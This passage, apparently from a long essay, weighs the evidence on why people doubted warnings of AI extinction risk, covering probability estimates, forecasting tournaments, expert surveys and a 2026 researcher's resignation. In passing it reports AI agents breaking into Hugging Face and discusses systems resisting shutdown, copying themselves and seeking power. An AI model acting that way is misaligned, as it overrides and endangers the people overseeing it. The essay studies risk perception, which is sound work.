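Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and every premise is more probable in the dangerous case. Within each case, the premises are independent. The table shows how the total changes as the premises' probabilities in the two cases move further apart.

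| Chance of each premise in the dangerous world | Chance of each premise in the safe world | Chance that all six hold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 30% | 5.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 26.6% |

Considered alone, each premise would get 50% in every row, yet the total in the last row is seventeen times the total in the first. Estimating each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true avoids this mistake. In the last row, if the first premise holds, the world is probably the dangerous one, so the chance of the second premise rises from 50% to 82%.

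Dependence between premises can also lower the probability that all of them are true. If machines' bad behaviour frightens governments into acting, then machines that misbehave are more likely to be stopped. When two premises each have a 50% chance of being true, the chance that both are true is 25% if they are independent, 50% if they are always true or false together, and zero if each rules out the other. A reliable estimate therefore requires knowing how the premises are connected, which is often the hardest part to judge.

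Bates used a more elaborate method in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* and reached a best estimate of about 1.6%. Bates mainly argued that a simple average misleads when the estimates for each step differ by several orders of magnitude, and calculated that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

Readers of the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, disputed how far to trust an average called the geometric mean. Suppose one expert puts a risk at 0.1% and another puts it at 40%. The ordinary average is about 20%, but the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, is 2%. Someone who thinks the two experts are equally likely to be right should act as if the risk were 20%, although there is a 50% chance that it is only 0.1%.

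### Numbers that nobody can check

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that governments should ignore all estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but there are no records of similar extinctions. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid by combining physics with observations of thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

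The doubters' best evidence comes from a tournament in late 2022, in which forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. At the end, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The middle half of the superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, put it between almost zero and 1%.

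A forecaster can greatly exaggerate the risk of rare disasters and still have an excellent record, so a record can't show whose estimates of those risks to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know an event's true probability. The first reports it, but the second never gives a figure below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. Yet the first would need around a hundred million forecasts to score reliably better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

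Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to act, but only in ways that would help even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, because a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept. They also claim that such restrictions would probably increase existential risk. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know which policies would increase it.

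Another reader argued that even with better data, it would be unclear what experts' estimates of the risk from AI meant. An astronomer can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. There is no comparable baseline for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of developing a product. An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% might be assuming strenuous efforts to prevent it or hardly any, so two experts who give the same number may disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is.

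The philosopher Huw Price accepts that the numbers are rough but rejects the conclusion. In *Big bang, low bar*, he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold might make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail, though they had no large trials to cite. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the risk at about one in 100. The shuttles flew 135 times and had two fatal accidents, so the engineers' estimate was far closer.

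The *Challenger* engineers had an advantage over AI researchers because they were judging a machine that already existed. Price acknowledges the difference in expertise, but replies that people often have to choose without reliable probabilities and that doing nothing is also a choice.

Price and his opponents disagree mainly about who has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on anyone who wants to restrict freedom, while Price places it on anyone who wants to set the danger aside. Both rules are sensible, and the choice between them depends on the policy. A ban on publishing AI models would do a lot of harm to people who have done nothing wrong, so it needs strong evidence. Paying researchers to find out whether the danger is real needs much less evidence.

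Narayanan and Kapoor also compare the warning to Pascal's wager, as do Richards and colleagues. The wager says people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else. With infinite stakes, any probability above zero would justify any sacrifice. Price agrees that this would be absurd, but says the probabilities experts give for the AI risk are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the experts made those numbers up. If they did, the risk could still be large, but the numbers wouldn't be evidence of it.

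### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

A person who thinks the risk is small can also object to the time people spend on it. Richards and colleagues argue that governments can pass only so many laws each year and researchers have limited attention, so making extinction a global priority would take effort away from surveillance, biased software and disinformation. It could also produce rules that make those problems worse. For example, a ban on publishing AI models might keep a dangerous system off the internet, but it could hinder efforts to make AI more transparent and prevent monopolies.

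In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that this happens to public concern. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that groups differed only in what they read about. In the third experiment, people separately rated whether AI could cause each harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

Headlines about catastrophe may even have made people more worried about present harms. In the first experiment, with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, people who read them rated AI's capacity to cause immediate harms 0.18 points higher on a five-point scale. In the third, with 4,800 Americans that June, the increase was 0.12 points and no longer significant after correction. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so chance alone could easily produce a few significant results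 in either direction. For the same reason, the second experiment's hint that the headlines distracted people from present harms deserves little weight.

Richards and colleagues could accept all of this, since voters can worry about both kinds of risk even if a legislature lacks the time to address both. Price answers that regulators will need to deal with both anyway, and that decisions made now may limit what they can do later. The two kinds overlap in practice, because rules about who is responsible when an AI agent breaks into a company would help with both ordinary crime and loss of control.

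Richards and colleagues also point out that society spends little on stopping asteroids, though a large one could end humanity. But astronomers spent decades finding most of the large asteroids that come near the Earth, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small one by crashing a spacecraft into it. People can give an unlikely danger serious attention without making it a global priority.

### The same doubt in 1965, 2015 and 2026

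Someone who read Good's article in 1965 could reasonably have kept the argument in mind and worked on something else. Computers could play a decent game of checkers but could not hold a conversation, and nobody knew how to build the machine he described, let alone make it safe. AI was also barely respectable. As late as 1976, the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote that his field had always been on the border of "crackpottery".

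By 2015, programs could recognise objects in photographs and learn to play video games, but each still did a narrow job, so it was reasonable to doubt predictions of when superintelligence would arrive. The view that research was pointless was harder to defend, because Russell had already explained why the problem of giving a machine the right purpose doesn't depend on the machine's design.

In 2026 sceptics can no longer argue that general systems don't exist or that AI hasn't behaved in worrying ways. But the objections about probabilities and about AI's dependence on people are almost as strong as they were, and nobody has yet shown that today's methods lead to superintelligence.

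Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, bases his argument on that last gap. He wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026) that nobody knows how to create a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible, and that just making language models larger won't be enough. He considers it an evasion to say that AI will work out the missing steps by improving itself, because this lets people discuss the result without engaging with the technical details.

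Newport attributes the Hugging Face attack to human recklessness. He argues that millions of programmers use similar agents with few problems, but that OpenAI gave its agents dangerous features, removed restrictions and contained them poorly. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping one will finish the course. He expects more "cyber mayhem" from such companies but not extinction, and he wants somebody to intervene.

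Newport is probably right that better precautions would have prevented the attack. But the warning did not depend on builders being careful. If the leading companies are as reckless as he says, his confidence must depend entirely on their being unable to build anything much more capable. That is a forecast about technology, and it has all the weaknesses of Simon's.

One of Newport's readers objected that early in 2026 the best AI systems could not score above 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning that doesn't depend on language, and that by September they had "completely solved" it. Another reader answered that such tests check knowledge rather than raw intelligence. Progress that fast would make it harder to be sure, as Newport is, that superintelligence is many innovations away, though high test scores don't prove that it is near.

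The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz is more concerned about how predictions affect people. She told The Irish Times in September 2026 that forecasts are guesses, and that what people want affects what they predict. In her book *Prophecy*, she contrasts two estimates. Nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, while the superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100. The two questions differ, but she concludes that estimates vary so much "because we are clueless".

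She also thinks the panic adds to the danger. Frightened people may freeze, or hand more power to those who promise to keep them safe, including the executives who are taking the risks. She compares those executives to the bankers of 2008, who gambled mostly with other people's money. She believes people create the future, so a prophecy of doom can make them forget they have a choice.

Véliz's claim of cluelessness should make her doubt low estimates as much as high ones, yet she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. Forecasters have also badly underestimated AI, as they did with the International Mathematical Olympiad. Her worry about power is easier to support, since governments have often used emergencies to take more of it. In the Quinnipiac poll that September, however, most Americans were worried about human survival and wanted independent safety standards, which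 would leave the companies less free to decide for themselves what is safe.

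## Evidence that tells the explanations apart

People who doubted the warning for good reasons may have given the same survey answers as people who doubted it to protect their careers. But the two groups should react differently when they hear the full argument or when their own forecasts fail. Since 2022, researchers have recorded several such reactions, mostly for other purposes.

### Whether learning the arguments changes minds

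If people dismissed the warning because they had never properly heard it, learning the argument should make them more worried. If they had too much to lose by believing it, those with the most at stake should stay unmoved however well they know the argument. If the argument is weak, people who study it closely should find its flaws and end up no more worried than before.

In a survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and compared their answers with their views on AI risk. One idea was instrumental convergence, the reason Bostrom's paper-clip machine would resist being stopped, and 63% of the experts had at most heard of the term. Those who knew it better were less likely to think that people exaggerate catastrophic risks (a correlation of −0.23) or that people can always turn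 off an AI that behaves badly (−0.30).

Field concluded that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. But these correlations are weak. Squaring them gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other can account for, about 5% and 9%. Knowing about the alignment problem, the most familiar of the four ideas, had almost no relation to concern. The sample also included ten safety researchers, most of whom Field found through an AI safety fellowship. These researchers could account for part of the correlation, because they know the vocabulary from their job and may have chosen that job because they were already worried.

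To test the effect of the arguments more directly, Field randomly gave each expert in the survey one of four texts: Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, Bill Joy's essay, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterward, but by too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. About 90% of the experts Field emailed never replied, and nobody knows how they would have reacted.

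The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed in March 2026 heard much more. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counter-arguments, and the audience also asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. However, 54 of them (61%) gave the same answer as before, while 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them.

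The less people knew before the talk, the more often they raised their estimates afterward. Most newcomers did, as did 39% of those who knew a moderate amount and 22% of those who knew a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. This is what we would expect if the argument persuades people mainly the first time they hear it. But newcomers' estimates before the talk were about the same as everyone else's, so in this audience, unlike in Field's survey, knowledge was not associated with concern.

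This audience had chosen to come, so even the newcomers were probably more open to the argument than most people. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Attendees who had just listened to him for an hour may have felt some pressure to give a higher number, even anonymously. Nobody has shown that the change lasted.

The two studies suggest that unfamiliarity explains some dismissal, especially among people who have barely encountered the argument. They provide little evidence about determined doubters, since few of them came to the Harvard talk and Field's texts were short. A better test would give several hundred AI researchers the best arguments for and against the warning, over several hours, and question them again months later. If researchers with shares in AI companies changed their views as much as those without, financial interests would look less important. If those who stayed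 sceptical could explain which premise they rejected and why, their doubt would look more like a reasoned judgement.

### Whether the two sides differ in facts, forecasts or values

The charity director who buys malaria nets accepts the danger but disagrees about what to do first. If most people who dismissed the warnings were like her, the two sides would differ mainly in their values. If the doubters had instead judged thin evidence differently, the two sides would differ in what they expect to happen and what they think would cause it.

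*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyzed arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, many with scientists and technologists. Language models extracted each guest's arguments and split them into premises, including unstated ones. This produced 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The models then compared the pessimistic arguments with the optimistic ones, pair by pair, to identify the root disagreements, which are those that did not follow from another disagreement.

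About 40% of the roots of the disputes concerned causes, such as whether a capable machine would seek power. Another 26% were forecasts, 19% were current facts and only 11% were values. Facts made up 39% of the premises, so they caused relatively few disputes for how often guests mentioned them.

LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what today's systems can do, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to have AI assistants that block hostile AI systems as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks that keeping a superintelligence safe forever is like building a perpetual motion machine, because it would need extremely complex software that never has a bug.

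The models might have overlooked disputes about values, because guests often leave their values unstated. But the same method classed about a third of the disagreements over AI companions as disputes about values, so it can detect them. Human reviewers also checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them. That check did not cover the sorting of disagreements into types, which the percentages depend on.

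A more serious limit, which Koçak and colleagues acknowledge, is that they analysed what people said and not why they believed it. A researcher who fears for his funding won't say so in public. He will say that superintelligence is a long way off, and the models will count that as a forecast. The study is therefore good evidence that prominent experts don't disagree mainly about values, but it can't show whether their forecasts are sincere. It also can't be applied to voters, many of whom told pollsters that they accepted the danger but cared more about something else.

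*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* describes a more intensive attempt to find the source of the disagreement. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for the points their disagreement depended on. The table gives the median answers.

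| Question | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

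The sceptics were familiar with the argument. They spent a median of 80 hours on the project, against 31 for the concerned group, and each side could summarise the other's case well. Estimates of the risk changed only slightly, and little of that change came from persuasion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because officials and the public had been paying more attention to the risk since the release of GPT-4.

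The third row of the table is evidence against one version of the second explanation. These sceptics were about as confident as the other side that machines would overtake people this century, so they did not think the best human minds would stay ahead. But they expected humans to stay in charge for about 350 years after that. They may have had good reasons, such as how slowly institutions change and how much physical work still needs people. They may also have been assuming that humans stay in charge whatever machines can do, which is the other version of the explanation. The institute listed this 350-year gap among its unanswered questions.

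Part of the difference also comes from the definition of a catastrophe. The definition covered extinction and any collapse that left fewer than a million people, or a tiny economy, for at least a million years. It did not cover machines taking control permanently while keeping eight billion people fed. The sceptics' 0.12% is therefore not their estimate of the chance of losing control, which is half of the warning.

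Some sceptics took the danger seriously. One wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

The institute asked which events before 2030 would change people's minds. For example, a sceptic might put the risk at 1% and think there is a 20% chance that testers will soon catch an AI system seeking power. If that happens, she would raise her estimate to 3.4%, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 0.4%. Weighted by their likelihood, the two estimates average to her present 1%. One of the most useful questions participants found was whether METR, a group that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would report a system able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two sides.

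The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps but said that real demonstrations would change their views. That is a reasonable position, and others can test whether it was true of them. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 was at least a partial demonstration. If the institute questioned the same eleven sceptics again and none had changed their views, it would be fair to wonder whether any demonstration could be enough. If they had changed their views, their earlier doubt would look more like a response to the evidence available in 2023.

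Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. The institute thinks this is mainly because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that new evidence has appeared. But the students in the smoke-filled room also treated one another's reactions as evidence, and this misled them.

The lack of movement may have less to do with AI than with arguments between experts in general. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what scholars said after working with their opponents on other disputed questions. About 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated.

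### Whether the doubters predicted AI well

Forecasts are a stricter test because events can prove them wrong. If doubters misjudged exponential growth or overrated human abilities, they should have underestimated what AI would soon do. If they understood the technology better than those giving the warnings, their short-term forecasts should have been more accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute had also run the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which few forecasters persuaded one another. The 169 specialists and superforecasters who took part also made forecasts about nearer events. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of those 38 were about well-known tests of AI, and the table shows the probability each group had given to the results that AI systems later achieved.

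| Result | Specialists in AI | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, underestimated it by more. Faster than expected improvement in language models would raise all four results, so it is fairer to count the superforecasters' errors as one large mistake about AI than as four separate ones.

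The superforecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies, so a general expectation of slow technological progress does not explain their error about AI. They predicted that hydrogen from renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also predicted that machines would remove about thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Climate specialists were further off on both. Across all the questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that continued existing trends.

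A newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported its first results, in which most forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were saying about imminent superintelligence. In late 2025 the panel predicted scores on a set of very hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

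The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had together already solved three, so the jump was smaller than it looks in percentages.

The panel did better in the spring of 2026, but AI again progressed quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of the longest programming task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system could complete 80% of the time. When the survey opened in April, the longest was an hour and a half. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and within three weeks METR had measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

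These errors do not show that the doubters were also wrong about extinction. In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outdo people at nearly all mental work by 2100, and a 0.12% chance of catastrophe. If only AI that powerful could cause the catastrophe, they must have thought it had about a 0.13% chance of doing so (0.12 divided by 0.9). If the olympiad result made them certain that such AI was coming, their estimate of the risk would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%. By the same calculation, the concerned group thought powerful AI had about a 23% chance of causing a catastrophe. Almost all of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do once it exists, which mathematics tests do not measure.

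An error about speed can still matter indirectly. If powerful AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2075, developers have forty fewer years to learn how to control it, so a sceptic who was counting on those years ought to raise the 0.13% estimate. Sceptics also thought that killing every human would be difficult even for an advanced AI, but someone who has repeatedly underestimated what machines can do should be less confident about that.

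Short-term accuracy in the tournament does not help in deciding whom to believe, because the more accurate forecasters did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of existential risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) adds some evidence of bias on the worried side. The participants most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, where events would soon have shown them to be wrong. They also overestimated how worried other people were. The paper suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result would embarrass them. That tendency applies to both sides and would explain why neither changed the other's mind.

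Doubters respond to events, at least when judging AI's importance. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the superforecasters on the newer panel raised their forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, where electricity counts as 8. Experts moved about half as far, from 7.86 to 8.06. People who were merely defending a belief would have had little reason to change their forecasts. But an impact as large as electricity's could be entirely good, so the higher forecasts don't show that doubters became more worried about AI.

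More olympiad results won't settle whether the sceptics were right about extinction. It would be more useful to forecast how often AI agents cause smaller harms, such as breaking into other companies' systems or resisting shutdown, because these are closer to what the two sides disagree about. Many of the tournament's remaining questions are due to be answered in 2030.

### What changed in September 2026

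Jacob Coxon's resignation tested the explanations on a much larger group. Coxon, a mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model. On 8 September he announced on X that he had left, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

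Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, replied in public that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he also said current models did not threaten extinction and that Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Coxon agreed about current models. He told CNN that the worst they could do was hack into something and damage infrastructure, and that the danger would come from a system that improved itself faster than people could supervise it.

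X counted more than 125 million views of the post, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Very little in it was new. Prospect pointed out that Bostrom, Hawking, Yudkowsky and Soares had said much the same for years. Hubinger's number wasn't unusual either, since about half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 had put the chance of the worst outcomes at 10% or more, though without his ten-year limit. A BBC interviewer still answered "Wow. Oh my god" when Hinton said the figure was "not unreasonable".

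Coxon's credibility is one possible reason for the attention. He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up money to speak. If people had dismissed the warning as a sales pitch, they should be less likely to dismiss it from someone with nothing to sell. Hubinger's reply may have mattered even more, because he still worked there. People who had kept quiet for fear of looking foolish could now point to a senior researcher, much as people can leave a building without embarrassment once a fire alarm sounds. But Mint notes that Coxon was not the first to leave a leading laboratory over safety, and Hinton, who is far better known, had done so in 2023.

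The incidents of that summer are another possible cause. They gave listeners real events to connect to the warning, which should matter both to people who judge danger by remembered examples and to sceptics who were waiting for a demonstration. Coxon called events like the Hugging Face attack "warning shots" and thought they made agreements between companies to slow down more likely. But the attack became public in mid-July, nearly eight weeks before he resigned, so it can't have produced September's reaction on its own.

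AI had also become visibly more capable since earlier warnings. In 2023 someone could answer Hinton by pointing to a chatbot's silly mistakes, but three years later many people worked with systems that could do hours of skilled programming. This cause best fits the view that doubt was reasonable, because the doubters would have changed their minds in response to better evidence. Prospect considered a mixture of causes possible, with Coxon's posts as the "final straw" after long-growing unease. Politicians were already paying attention. According to SmarterArticles, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before the resignation.

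Nobody can divide the reaction among these causes, because they depended on one another. The agents could break into Hugging Face only because they had become so capable, and Coxon's warning was easier to believe after the break-in. Also, no comparable country had only the incidents or only a researcher's resignation.

It isn't clear that many people changed their minds. The polls that repeated an earlier question found about as many Americans worried in the autumn of 2026 as before. AI may have become more important to voters, but pollsters measured this with different questions in June and October. Some people were indifferent to the news. The Indian Express editorial *AI can kill humanity in a decade?*, for example, listed nuclear weapons, floods and melting glaciers and remarked that AI "just needs to get in line". The editorial did not dispute the danger, but treated it as a low priority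 and with some ridicule.

The clearest change was among the heads of AI companies. Within days of the resignation, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* reports Coxon's claim that executives had long expressed fear in private while choosing sensible words for the press. If so, what they were willing to say changed in September more than what they believed. Outsiders cannot check those private conversations, but Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all signed the statement on extinction in 2023, so their support for slowing down was the new part.

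When reporters asked President Trump on 11 September whether extinction concerned him, he said it did not and that he was worried about losing the AI race. Voters often take their view of an unfamiliar subject from the politicians they support, so his answer may have widened the gap between the parties. But YouGov's figures for liberals and conservatives compare 2023 with September 2026, so the gap could have opened at any time in between.

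A survey that asked the same people the same questions in August and October could have distinguished what people believed from how much the issue mattered to them, and shown when the parties diverged. Researchers could still test the causes by giving eight groups the same warning and varying whether the speaker had resigned or still ran an AI company, whether the text described the Hugging Face attack, and whether it described AI's recent progress. Participants would then say how likely a catastrophe was and, separately, how much the risk would affect their vote. The answers would show what persuades people now, which may differ from what persuaded them in September, since most participants would already have heard about all three.
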